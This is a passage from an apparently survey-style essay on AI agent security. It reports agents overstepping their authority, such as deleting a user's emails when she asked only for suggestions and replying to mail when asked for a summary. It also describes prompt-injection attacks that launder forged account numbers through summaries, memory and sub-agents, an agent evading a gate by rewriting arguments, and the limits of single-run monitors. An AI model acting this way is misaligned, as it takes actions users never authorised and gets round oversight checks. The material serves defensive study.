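In *What Guides the Agent?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for the instruction the agent followed, and then ask whether its source had enough authority. Their system, AttnLocate, approximates the two functions that Siu and colleagues described as oracles, one for finding the instruction and one for finding its source.

AttnLocate combines attention weights from across the model, with the most emphasis on the layers about two-thirds of the way through. A small neural network searches these weights for the start and end of an outside passage that worked as an instruction for the proposed call. If it finds such a passage s, AttnLocate looks up who provided it and flags the call y if

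rank(provider of s) < rank required for y

The developer sets both ranks. If AttnLocate finds no outside instruction, it lets the call through.

Gao and colleagues tested AttnLocate on attacks hidden in tool descriptions and in tool results, using open models from six families. On average, it caught 93.4 percent of successful attacks and raised false alarms on 6.7 percent of the other cases. The passages it found overlapped well with the actual instructions, with the shared text making up 74 percent of the total length the two covered.

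AttnLocate needs the model's attention weights, so a company can use it only if it runs the model itself or the model's provider offers AttnLocate. The researchers trained a separate detector for each combination of model and dataset. A detector trained on one model also worked on others, though less accurately. AttnLocate caught 97 percent of attacks in contexts of up to 256 tokens but only 86 percent in those above 2,048 tokens, which is still much less than a morning's mail.

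In principle, AttnLocate handles Alice's account number better than PACT does. The number returned by the banking tool isn't an instruction, so AttnLocate should not flag it. But Gao and colleagues didn't use matched cases like those in the audit, so it is unclear how often the detector would wrongly flag a necessary value as an instruction. If a forger changes the account number on an otherwise genuine invoice, the new number isn't an instruction either, and the money goes to the forger.

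The ranks can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues tried three policies: one that gave authority only to the system and the user, one that added tool descriptions, and one that also added tool results. AttnLocate's accuracy was similar under all three, but the policy determined which calls counted as unauthorised. The test shows that AttnLocate can apply different policies, but not which one a company should choose.

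### "Do whatever the list in this file says"

Suppose the landlord tells her agent "Do whatever the list in this file says". The file then determines both the agent's actions and the values used in them, as she intended. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, point out that the same sentence in a document can be content or a command depending on the request. If a document says to send a report to a certain address, an agent asked to summarise the document should mention that instruction, but should send the report if it was asked to carry out the document's instructions.

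One line of the landlord's list is an instruction to pay 4,200 euros to the account ending in 0958. PACT would block the payment because the account number comes from a file. AttnLocate would detect that the line guided the agent, and would flag the payment unless the file had a high enough rank. If the developer raised the file's rank to the user's, AttnLocate would let the agent follow every line on the list, including any that a stranger had added.

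AgentWatcher's rules also lean towards allowing everything. Wang and colleagues exempt content from a source that the user named, and they have the model excuse any instruction that leads to an action the task requires. When the task is to follow the list, every line of the list meets both conditions.

Chang and colleagues propose a middle course, in which not every instruction in a trusted source is authorised, because the user's task and the system's policy limit what the user has delegated. For the landlord's list, these limits might cover who can edit the file, which kinds of action the agent may take because of it and how much money the agent may spend. If only the landlord can edit the list, a record of who wrote each line is enough to show that the payment was her decision. If her tenant can edit it too, the agent needs to know which of them added the payment, and whether she meant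 to let the tenant spend her money.

Her request doesn't settle this, so the agent has to infer the limits. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested whether models respect much clearer limits. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the two emails in each pair differing in one clause. One version falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, and the other did not. The user either asked only for a summary of her mail or told the assistant to reply and confirm receipt.

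When the user had authorised replies, Llama 3.3 70B sent one in more than 97 percent of cases. When she had asked only for a summary, it still replied to 54 percent of the emails that claimed permission and 50 percent of those that didn't. The false claim made little difference. The larger problem was that the model often went beyond the request. A version trained to resist prompt injection did worse, replying to 88 and 85 percent respectively. These are older open models, so the rates may not apply to current agents, but the experiment shows that training a model to resist injected commands doesn't necessarily teach it which actions its user has authorised.

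Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate actions. Suppose an email says that the head of department has approved a refund. A policy that accepts the claim allows the refund when the claim is false, and a policy that rejects it blocks the refund when the claim is true. This is the matched-pair argument again, except that the context of the action is also identical. Both arguments depend on what evidence the agent has. If the agent can ask the head of department or check a signed approval, its evidence differs between the two cases. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the paper's title.

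Programmers delegate in this open-ended way all the time. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) studies README files, which explain how to install a piece of software. An agent installing the software has to follow a stranger's instructions, and the paper found that agents also followed malicious ones, wherever they appeared in the file. They opened links and followed the instructions there without asking the user.

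Some tasks require untrusted content to drive an important action. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) calls these tasks the deepest open problem for defences that keep untrusted content out of the agent's plan. Nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks can be made secure. The usual answer is to ask the user, but an attacker can try to fool the user too.

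### Unauthorised actions without an attacker

An agent can also exceed its authority without an instruction from an outsider. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, describe a user, Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few messages. These emails were unimportant, but Emily had asked only for suggestions.

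The researchers collected 44 real cases in which agents had overstepped and developed them into AuthorizationBench, a benchmark of 286 tasks. Each task has a contract

A = (I, C, O)

where I is the user's instruction, C is a list of ways to complete the task, and O is a list of actions that the user did not authorise. The agent's tools allow it to take the actions in O, but it can always complete the task without them. For example, a user might ask an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. Reading the forum is within the user's instruction, but posting her code there from her account is not.

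Zhang and colleagues tested four recent models at two levels of reasoning effort and with three kinds of agent software, in 6,864 runs. The agents did something unauthorised in 19.2 percent of these runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 percent for one of GLM 5.3. Overall, the rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3 percent) and high reasoning effort (19.1 percent).

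Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. This goes too far, because they built the tasks around situations where agents had already overstepped, and ordinary tasks may be much safer. But the benchmark also misses some kinds of overstepping, because it counts only the actions listed in O.

The overall figure also includes attacks, since 118 of the 286 tasks contain malicious text. Zhang and colleagues compared the two situations using 87 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair contained an injection, and the other put the agent under some ordinary pressure, such as a vague request, an expired instruction in its memory or a shortcut that was easier than the permitted route. The agents overstepped in 17.6 percent of runs with an injection and 23.5 percent of runs with ordinary pressure. All four models overstepped more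 often under ordinary pressure, possibly because developers train models to resist injected commands but pay less attention to everyday misunderstandings.

Agents that asked the user a question before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for those that didn't. This doesn't prove that asking helps, because agents may ask more often in tasks where the limits are easier to notice. The simulated user also answered promptly and never approved an unauthorised action, which most real users couldn't match. Agents often asked too late. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it made contact only after its first unauthorised action.

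In Emily's case, AttnLocate would find no outside instruction and allow the deletions. PACT might block them if it classed the source of the message identifiers as untrusted, but it would then also block deletions she had ordered after reading the agent's suggestions. A monitor that compares the action with her request is more likely to judge correctly, because she asked for a list and the agent deleted her mail.

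## What happens to provenance in summaries, memory and hand-offs between agents?

A monitor that compares an action with the user's request needs a record of which text came from the user and which came from outside, as do labels, counterfactual reruns and rules about arguments. That record is easy to keep in a short session, because the software around the agent marks each message as coming from the user or from a tool. But agents also summarise long sessions, save notes for later and give work to other agents. Each time, a model writes new text based on the old text, and the marks don't automatically carry over.

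### From a web page to another agent's task

Suppose that on Monday the landlord asks her agent to compare roofers. One of the web pages it reads was written by a forger and includes the line "Norvell Roofing now takes payment at the account ending in 0958". At this point, the software still marks the line as a tool result. When the session runs long, the software replaces the early part with a summary that includes "Norvell Roofing: pay to account ending in 0958". The agent then saves a note to memory: "For Norvell, use the account ending in 0958". On Friday, the landlord tells a second agent, which handles her bills, to pay Norvell for the repair. That agent loads the note along with her real preferences and sends 4,200 euros to the forger.

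By Friday, the note reads like the landlord's own instruction. A monitor that compares the payment with her request would see no mismatch, because the payment goes to the roofer she named. A tracker that labels only tool results leaves the note unlabeled. A rerun that weakens only outside text leaves the note unchanged, so the agent proposes the same payment again. NeuroTaint's graph extends across sessions and could connect the payment to the web page, but only after the payment has been made.

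### Summaries

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a session nears that limit, the software has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) contrasts this with memory, where a program decides what to store and a developer can add a check to that decision. Compaction has no such decision to check, because every long session needs it and the summariser must process everything in the context.

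*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studied how compaction affects Progent, a defence that turns the user's request into a policy before any tool runs. The policy lists the tools the agent may call and limits their arguments, and ordinary software enforces it. With Progent's usual single policy per session, the agent completed a second task in only 7 of 60 sessions. When the researchers had Progent write a new policy for each request, that number rose to 41.

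Progent treats the latest user message as the request, but the user may not have written that message. Claude Code inserts its summaries into the conversation as user messages, and so does OpenAI's Codex when it compacts the conversation on the user's machine. This happened in all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded. In one of their examples, a user asks a banking agent how much she spent in March. A transaction record contains an instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because her question doesn't call for one. The summary then lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, and Progent's next policy allows exactly one payment, to the attacker's account.

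The result depended on where the summary appeared. The new policy named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases when GPT-4o mini's summaries appeared as user messages, but in none of 28 when the same summaries appeared as tool results.

For the policy to name the attacker's account, the summary has to keep the account number and the model that writes the policy has to treat it as the user's choice. If s is the share of summaries that keep the number, and c is the share of those that lead to a policy naming it, the overall rate is s × c. A model that never sees the number can only guess it. Fei and colleagues prove that a policy of ℓ characters then contains it with probability at most

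ℓ² 2⁻ʰ

where h measures, in bits, how unpredictable the number is. For a random ten-digit number and a policy of 1,000 characters, this is about 1 in 10,000. In their tests, 918 of 1,472 summaries dropped the attacker's identifier, and none of the resulting policies named it.

Leaving the attacker's account number out of a summary doesn't make the resulting policy safe, because the policy may not restrict the recipient at all. Of 410 banking policies based on such summaries, 78 would still have allowed the attacker's payment. The agent can get the number again by rereading the poisoned record.

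A summary can also warn that some text is suspicious. Policies named the attacker's identifier in 7 of 230 cases when the summary included such a warning, compared with 349 of 536 when it didn't. When the attacker wrote a command, two newer models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, added a warning in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the identifier. They rarely added one when the attacker only stated a false fact.

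In another test, a tenant gives the agent her landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice comes from the attacker and gives a different account number, but it contains no instructions. After compaction, the tenant asks the agent to pay the rent. Policies based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker in 91 percent of cases, or 59 percent when GPT-5.5 wrote the policy. Policies based on the tenant's own messages never allowed it.

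Fei and colleagues explain this with the same bound that limits an action-only monitor. A system that has only the text can treat genuine and forged records differently only to the extent that their texts differ. A good summariser can recognise an injected command because it doesn't look like a business record. But a false account number in an ordinary notice may look exactly like a true one, and then a better summariser doesn't help. The tenant had stated the right account herself, so a record of who wrote each number would have been enough to tell the two apart.

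The researchers themselves applied Progent to the products' summaries, so these results don't show that Claude Code or Codex would have made the payments. Codex has its own reviewer, Guardian. Since 15 October, OpenAI has attributed summaries to the assistant when it presents them to Guardian. Fei and colleagues rewrote a summary to claim that the user wanted the next payment to go to the attacker. Guardian approved 5 of 33 such payments before OpenAI's change and none after it.

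### Keeping the user's own words

Fei and colleagues propose giving the summary to the agent but only the user's own messages to Progent:

1. When a message arrives from the user, trusted software numbers it and adds a tag computed with a secret key. Nobody without the key can make a valid tag for different text.
2. At compaction, the software copies the tagged messages word for word and signs the complete list in order.
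3. Before Progent writes a policy, a gate verifies the tags, the order and the number of messages. If any check fails, the policy allows no tool calls.

An attacker may be able to alter the list through a session file that the agent can edit, so all three checks are necessary. The tags prevent him from adding a forged message, the signed order prevents him from replaying an old one, and the count prevents him from leaving out the latest one. If the landlord wrote "Pay Norvell" and later "Don't pay Norvell after all", leaving out the second message would restore an instruction she had cancelled.

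In 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes, 7 attacks succeeded when the summary served as the user's request, and none succeeded when the gate was in place and the agent read the summary. The researchers also designed eight attacks on the gate, and none got any of the attacker's text into Progent's input. The checks take less than half a millisecond.

Simply presenting the summary as a tool result also stopped every attack in the 40 episodes, and the agent completed 18 tasks, compared with 19 when the researchers added the gate. But this change removes the user's earlier messages from Progent's input. In the tenant's case, a policy based only on her last message did not restrict the recipient in any session.

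The gate protects only what the user has stated, so it doesn't help with a request like "Pay the invoice in my inbox" unless someone authenticates the sender. Fei and colleagues tested the gate on replayed sessions but have not built it into a working product.

### Notes in memory

Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested how well memory systems preserve the limits on a source's authority. Their benchmark pairs cases that have the same claim and the same later task but sources of different authority. They tested seven memory systems with each of seven language models, and in 48 of the 49 combinations the system kept claims but lost the limits on how an agent could use them. When agents worked from these stored claims without any record of authority, they took unauthorised actions in 50.3 percent of cases on average.

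A note's wording may contain no trace of its origin, so the software has to store the origin when it saves the note. The system in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) stores the note's source, trust level, rewrite history and risk labels, and whether it derives from outside material. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) records which agent wrote the note, the protocol it used, how trusted it was at the time, and all later changes. These records help an investigator find everything a malicious agent wrote, but they wouldn't lead back to the forger's web page, because the landlord's own agent wrote that note.

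*Utility Under Attack* (2026) bases a note's trust level on how its content arrived. Content from the user ranks above content from tools, web pages and other agents. A writer can give a note a lower level than the writer's own, but not a higher one. The software can assign these levels without judging whether the content is true, so a note at any level may be accurate or wrong.

Memory systems also merge notes. Suppose the landlord's note is "Pay Norvell when the roof is finished" and a note from the web page is "Norvell's account ends in 0958". The merged note is an instruction to pay the account ending in 0958 when the roof is finished. If the merged note gets the landlord's trust level, she appears to have chosen the forger's account. If it gets the lower of the two levels, the attack fails, but her order to pay Norvell no longer counts as hers. A better system would keep the notes apart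 or label the order and the account number separately.

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a system that limits how much an untrusted source can change what an agent believes. When a web page falsely claimed that a project had moved to a different database, a basic memory always accepted the claim, while the new system never did. But the new system always accepted the same claim when it came through a trusted tool that had read the attacker's data. It never accepted the claim when the untrusted label was passed on through the tool, but the paper leaves building this tracking to future work. The limit also blocked genuine corrections from untrusted sources, while the basic memory accepted them.

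*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) applies the same rule to the agent's own notes. If an agent rewrites untrusted content in its own words, the note still has only the authority of the untrusted source.

In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, rewritten notes led the agent to take the attacker's action in 93 percent of synthetic cases with Qwen2.5-14B. In another set of cases, based on recorded runs, 52 percent of attacks succeeded even after a filter screened the notes' content. Storing the notes' provenance and applying fixed rules stopped outside notes from authorising the tested high-risk actions by themselves. The agent could still take harmless actions that had confirmation.

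### Delegation and the limits of capabilities

An agent that receives a task from another agent may never see the user's words. In Claude Code, for example, a parent agent can start a sub-agent to handle part of a task, and it writes the prompt that the sub-agent receives as its first user message. If the parent has copied an account number from a web page into this prompt, the number appears to come from the user.

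The sub-agent may also have permissions that the web page's author lacks, which makes it a potential confused deputy like the compiler at Tymshare. Hardy's remedy was capabilities, which are tokens that carry permission to use a resource. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) examines mathematically whether this remedy is enough. It defines a program as safe if, for every protected location, the attacker either can't affect the final value or could have written that value directly.

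Capabilities prevent the Tymshare attack, but they don't help if the deputy already has the capability and the attacker influences how the deputy uses it. Rajani and colleagues give three examples, which have close equivalents for the landlord's agent.

| Attack | In the mathematical model | For the landlord's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The deputy copies the attacker's value into a fixed, protected location | The agent may edit her list of suppliers' accounts, and copies in a number from a forged email |
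| Implicit influence | The attacker's yes or no determines which of two fixed values the deputy writes | A forged email claiming that the roof is finished makes the agent release a fixed payment |
| Initial heap | The program's memory already contains a capability, and the deputy uses it to write the attacker's value | The agent finds an old permission to edit the list in its notes, and uses it to save a number from a web page |

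Full provenance tracking prevents all three. The system labels each value according to the least trusted data that went into it. It also keeps a label, called pc, for the data that determined which branch of the program is running. Before the deputy writes a value v to a location r, the system checks that

ℓᵣ ⊓ ℓᵥ ⊓ pc ≥ O(r)

where ℓᵣ is the label on the choice of location, ℓᵥ is the label on the value, and O(r) is the trust level of the location's owner. The symbol ⊓ combines labels into the highest level that is no higher than any of them. In the value attack, ℓᵥ is too low, and in the implicit attack, pc is too low. In the initial heap attack, both ℓᵣ and ℓᵥ are too low.

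Rajani and colleagues prove that this prevents every confused-deputy attack in their model, except in steps where the programmer has explicitly accepted outside influence. A compiler that charges by the size of a customer's program needs such an exception, because the customer's program has to affect the bill. The proof covers only runs that finish, so an attacker may still be able to stop the deputy from working.

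Full tracking also stops some harmless programs. In one example with no attacker, the system halts the program because a less trusted value determines what it writes to a more trusted location. Tracking is even harder in an agent, because a language model has no visible branches for pc to follow. The safe equivalent is to give each output the labels of everything the model has read, which leads to label creep.

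Gallo (2026), in *Beyond Proof of Possession*, applies a related idea to chains of agents. An agent may be entitled to write a file in one chain of events and not in another, even if it presents the same key both times. If Cᵢ is the set of actions permitted at step i, a valid hand-off requires

Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ

so authority can shrink from one step to the next but can't grow. In *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026), Gallo extends this rule to branches that meet, where the next step may take only those actions that every branch permits. Suppose one sub-agent may only read the landlord's mail and another may only make payments. A step that combines their results may do neither unless someone explicitly authorises it. The guarantee assumes that the recorded history includes every request that caused a protected action.

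### Conflux

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, propose a system that allows an action only if everyone who influenced it has permission to take it. For a set X of influencing principals, the permitted actions are

Permitted(X) = { a : every u in X has permission for a }

Conflux gets these permissions from the organisation's existing access-control system. In one example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status from Ben's report. Ava and Ben both influence the update, so the agent may make it only if both have permission.

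This rule stops the forged bill, because its sender has no permission to make payments from the landlord's account. But the real Norvell Roofing has no such permission either, so if the landlord said "Pay the invoice in my inbox", Conflux would block payment even if the invoice was genuine. The design includes a way for her to delegate limited authority to Norvell, but the running system doesn't support it yet. The order of work also matters, because an agent can make a payment the landlord has ordered and then read her mail, but it may no longer pay if it reads an outsider's email first.

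Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that Conflux prevents unauthorised influence under five assumptions:

- Every consequential action passes through the check.
- The provenance record includes everyone whose input influenced the action, including its choice of tool or recipient.
- The software applies the rule correctly.
- It rechecks the exact action against current permissions as it executes it.
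- The set of influencing principals is known and isn't empty.

They consider accurate provenance the most contestable of these. It requires a new document to keep the authors of all its sources. If A(d) is the set of authors recorded for document d, then every source d′ of that document must satisfy

A(d′) ⊆ A(d)

Otherwise, Ava could copy an attacker's text into a new document that lists only her as its author, leaving no record that the text came from the attacker. The landlord's summary and note omitted the forger in the same way.

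Even a complete list of who wrote the messages an agent read can miss an attacker. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe an attacker who controls a message gateway, delivers a genuine message and withholds another that conflicts with it. For example, the attacker could deliver the roofer's bill but withhold the later email in which the roofer withdraws it. The agent would then pay the bill because of the attacker, even though everything it read came from an honest author.

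Buckley and Schroeder de Witt have tested Conflux on small mathematical models and on AgentDojo. The AgentDojo runs only read data, so they don't show whether Conflux can stop a harmful action by a real agent.

A separate simulation, which used no language model, compared three permission checks across 351 delegation cases. Checking only the requester's permissions failed in all 48 vulnerable cases. Checking everyone who might have written the data prevented all 48 violations but blocked 35 of 208 legitimate tasks. Checking only the actual contributors, which requires precise provenance, prevented the same violations and blocked no legitimate tasks.

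### AGATE

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that recognises only the operator's settings and the approvals that the software running the agent has recorded. It doesn't accept claims of approval in notes or documents. If someone forges a note to claim that the landlord has approved all future payments, the note gives the agent no authority.

Each recorded approval covers calls to one tool, with exact arguments, in one session. By default, it expires after 30 minutes or three uses, and each call that AGATE allows because of the approval counts as one use. If the landlord approves a payment to the account ending in 7731, the agent can't use that approval to pay the account ending in 0958.

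AGATE also keeps a ledger of the files, web addresses and other targets that the agent has recently tried to affect. A repeated attempt on the same target needs a new approval, even if the content has changed. To track data, AGATE stores fingerprints of text from outside sources and looks for matches in what the agent sends or writes. If the agent tries to edit a protected memory file, AGATE saves the edit as a draft for the operator to review.

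The paper's 153 attack chains show what agents did without AGATE. In one batch of routinely worded attacks, agents carried out the attack in 23 of 52 runs. The researchers tested AGATE itself in 252 runs across 63 scenarios. Half the runs used DeepSeek Harness, where AGATE could block calls, and half used OpenCode, where it could only record them.

Twelve of these scenarios involved business tools, such as those for refunds and messages. The agent made the call the researchers were watching for in all 12 on OpenCode and in 2 on DeepSeek Harness. But the agents received an instruction containing the scenario's content only on OpenCode, so the difference may have little to do with AGATE.

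Of the two calls on DeepSeek Harness, one was legitimate and the other was a request to permanently delete emails from a simulated mailbox, based on a forged approval in memory. AGATE blocked the agent's first deletion attempt because of where its data came from. The agent then rewrote the arguments, which no longer matched the stored text, and AGATE allowed its next deletion request.

Text matching also causes false alarms. AGATE blocked at least one call in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, mostly because the agent had legitimately reused text from a file. The researchers didn't measure how many of these tasks the agent still completed. AGATE may also accept a message with several recipients when only one of them matches the operator's advance authorisation, so a message to both Norvell and a forger could pass because Norvell is authorised.

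## What stays hidden from a monitor that sees a whole run?

Many of the failures described so far come from missing records. For example, a monitor misses a forged bill because it has no record of where an account number came from. Even with a complete and accurate record of everything the agent read and did, a monitor could still miss one kind of harm, in which each run looks acceptable by itself and the problem is how the agent's behaviour changes from one situation to another.

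*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a scheduling assistant. A user asks it to find a time for a team meeting. She lets it tell her colleagues when she is free or busy, but not why. In one run, a busy slot in her calendar is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers her colleagues slot 10. In another, the same busy slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Slots 10 and 11 are free in both runs, so either is a proper answer. But a colleague who knows this pattern can work out from the offer whether she has an interview.

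### Rules about one run and rules about many

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of rule. A trace property is a rule that each run keeps or breaks by itself. One of the paper's examples is a ban on writing to the network after reading a file. A program satisfies a trace property if every run it can produce keeps the rule.

A hyperproperty is a rule about the whole set of runs that a program can produce. One example is a rule that the average response time across all runs must be under a second. No rule about single runs can express this, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. If the rule instead limits the average within each run, it is a trace property, which can be checked one run at a time.

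Noninterference is a hyperproperty about secrets. Its original form requires that deleting every command from users with access to secrets would change nothing that other users observe. For deterministic programs, a common version requires any two runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs, even if their secret inputs differ.

Clarkson and Schneider give an example of a leak that can't be attributed to any single run. A program holds a secret bit h and may output 0, 1 or h. Both 0 and 1 are possible outputs whatever h is, so the set of possible outputs doesn't depend on the secret. If a programmer changes the program so that it always outputs h, every run of the new program was also a possible run of the old one, but the output now always reveals the secret. Removing possible runs can never make a program violate a trace property, but here it violates a hyperproperty,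 the requirement that the set of possible outputs not depend on the secret.

Sometimes a few runs are enough to prove a violation. A rule is a 2-safety hyperproperty if every violation can be proved with at most two finite runs. The scheduling assistant's two runs are such a proof. Other rules need more runs. If a program splits a secret into k shares and must never output all of them across its runs, proving a violation may take k runs that each output one share.

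### What a monitor of one run can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program when it is about to break one. The monitor has no information about future steps or about other runs that could have happened, so whether a run breaks a rule must depend on that run alone. Later steps can't excuse an earlier violation, because the program might stop before it reaches them. Every violation must also become apparent after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never act.

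A rule that meets these requirements is a safety property, which forbids some definite bad event that nothing later can undo. Schneider concludes that if a rule isn't a safety property, no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly that rule. Combining monitors doesn't help, because a combination of safety properties is also a safety property. Monitors that can insert or suppress actions, as well as stop the program, can enforce some other rules, but only rules about single runs.

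A monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead. To stop a program from sending out a file's contents, for example, it can forbid all messages after the program has read the file. This monitor needs only two states, one for before the read and one for after. But it also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file. Schneider points out that every monitor of this kind that is said to prevent information flow enforces some stricter rule. Label creep results from the same compromise.

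### A condition on what the agent discloses

Assistants often need some confidential information to do their job. The scheduling assistant, for instance, has to know which slots are busy. Pandey and colleagues therefore let the policy specify which part of the confidential information may affect what the assistant discloses. They require that, for any two runs t and t′ that the agent can produce,

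if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low(t) is the declared purpose and any other non-sensitive inputs, and hi(t) is the sensitive information the agent may read. The function D selects the part of hi(t) that disclosures may depend on, given the purpose, which in the example is whether each slot is free. The output obs(t) is what the agent discloses, and α keeps only the parts of it that matter to the policy. In the example, these are the slots offered, any reason given, the level of detail and the recipient.

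The assistant's two runs break this condition. The request is the same and the same slots are free, but the assistant offers different slots.

A monitor that sees one run at a time can detect such a violation only if it sometimes raises false alarms. Suppose the monitor flags a run t, and consider an agent whose only possible run is t. The condition then compares what t discloses only with itself, so the agent complies and the flag is a false alarm. A monitor that never raises false alarms therefore can't flag any run.

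In the example, an assistant that always offers slot 11 reveals nothing about the interview, but in a week with an interview, its run can be identical to the leaking assistant's run.

The proof covers every monitor that sees one run at a time, including one that can read the confidential calendar entry, but it depends on a very strict definition of a false alarm. Suppose the assistant writes in its reasoning, "The busy slot is an interview, so I'll offer slot 11". Flagging the run would count as a false alarm, because some agent could write that sentence and offer slot 11 every week, whatever was in the calendar. In practice, the sentence would be good evidence of a leak, and most companies would accept the small risk of being wrong.

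Xu makes a similar distinction between proving a leak and finding statistical evidence of one. A single run never proves a leak, because there is always a compliant system and a leaking system that could both have produced it. But if leaking systems produce some runs more often than compliant ones do, a monitor can tell the two apart better than chance, up to the total variation bound.

The condition also has no effect if the policy leaves the agent no choice. If only one slot is free and the assistant has to offer it, nothing hidden can change the offer. Violations are possible only when the agent's purpose leaves some choices open, as it does for most useful assistants.

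### Provenance along a path is different

The theorem doesn't apply to the landlord's forged bill. Pandey and colleagues prove that a rule about the path data took to an action is a safety property of single runs. If the rule is that no account number from an outside email may reach a payment, one run in which this happens proves a violation. A monitor that records the path can stop the payment. The action-only monitor in the matched-pair argument lacked this record, and adding it solves that problem.

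They also prove that a monitor with the right records of one run can check three other kinds of rule: actions must stay within the user's task, disclosures must stay within what she has consented to, and an agent must confirm that delegated authority is still valid before using it.

The impossibility result concerns hidden dependence on information that the purpose doesn't authorise. In the scheduling example, the confidential reason affects only which of two permitted slots the assistant picks. The assistant doesn't copy the word "interview" into its message, so the monitor has no data flow to record. FIDES doesn't aim to prevent leaks through choices like this one.

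Pandey and colleagues also checked six existing approaches against eight kinds of failure. Asking a person to approve each tool call covered none of the eight, Task Shield covered one, RTBAS three and CaMeL five. FIDES and SafeFlow, another system that labels information, each covered seven. None of the six covered hidden dependence. These counts are best-case estimates, because the researchers assessed the published designs without running the systems.

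### Testing judges on the hidden case

Pandey and colleagues built a tool called AL-Synth to generate test cases with a logic solver instead of a language model. It models two copies of an agent and searches for pairs of runs in which every step passes its local check and the authorised information is the same, but the disclosures differ. For the scheduling assistant, it found a pair of three-step runs in which the assistant collects the calendar data, aggregates it and reports a slot.

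The researchers then had nine language models judge these steps one at a time. They wrote ten versions of the scenario, with different slots, reasons and wording, and ran each version three times. As controls, they used a harmless case in which both runs offered the same slot, and an obvious attack in which injected text made the agent forward information to an outsider. Finally, they showed each model both runs together. The table gives the number of trials, out of 30, in which each model objected.

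| Judge | Hidden case, step by step | Harmless case | Injected forward | Hidden case, both runs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 3 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 30 | 17 |
| Each of the six others | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Eight of the nine models never blocked the hidden case when they judged it step by step. Kimi did so three times, but it also blocked the harmless case once, so it was probably just being cautious. The models weren't simply approving everything, since all nine blocked the injected forward every time. When they saw both runs, eight models caught the hidden case in all 30 trials. Llama caught it in only 17, so a model can have the necessary evidence and still fail to use it.

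The researchers don't report how often the models objected to a harmless pair when they saw both runs, so the last column doesn't show whether the models can tell a leaking pair from a harmless one.

The judges also saw one step at a time, whereas the theorem covers monitors that see the whole run. Xu tested monitors on longer versions of the customer-service records, built so that leaked and correct values were equally likely to appear. Guessing would score 50 percent, and the monitors averaged between 49.6 and 50.3 percent accuracy whether the session had 2 turns or 64.

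Pandey and colleagues repeated the scheduling example in LangGraph, a common toolkit for building agents, and added checks on tool permissions, purpose, provenance and consent. The checks allowed all three steps in both runs, but a program that compared the two runs found the violation. The researchers programmed the dependence themselves, so the test shows that these checks miss it but doesn't show that agents built with LangGraph behave this way.

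### Small disclosures that add up

A monitor that sees the whole run can catch a different kind of failure that also passes a check on each action. Suppose the landlord lets her agent tell tradesmen about at most three of her free afternoons in total. The agent mentions two to the roofer, two others to the plumber and two more to the electrician. Each message is within the limit, but together they reveal six afternoons. To catch this, the monitor only has to keep a running total of the afternoons revealed.

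Pandey and colleagues tested such a case with a calendar agent running on Qwen3-30B. Without a guard, the agent disclosed more in total than the user had consented to in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked each action against the declared purpose made little difference, and the agent still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that tracked the total eliminated these failures and blocked nothing in two sets of 60 harmless runs. A second agent, using Gemma 4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

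The guard works because all the disclosures it counts happen in one run. If the agent spread the same disclosures over several sessions, a guard that restarted its count each session would miss them, as in the example of the secret split into shares. A guard that kept its total between sessions could still catch them, since it would in effect be monitoring one long run.

### Accepting false alarms, auditing or comparing runs

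Pandey and colleagues conclude that there are three ways to detect hidden dependence: accept false alarms, audit the agent offline, or compare runs while the agent is working. The easiest way to do the first is to block every disclosure once the agent has read something confidential, but the scheduling assistant could then never propose a meeting after reading the full calendar. A monitor could instead flag only suspicious cases, but it would miss leaks that left no sign in the run.

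In an offline audit, the auditor runs the agent many times with different secrets and compares the results. Pandey and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, keeping the free and busy slots the same and changing only the hidden reason. They found no leak in 80 trials, which puts the true leak rate at no more than 3.7 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The result applies only to the model and tasks they tested, and an update to the model could change it.

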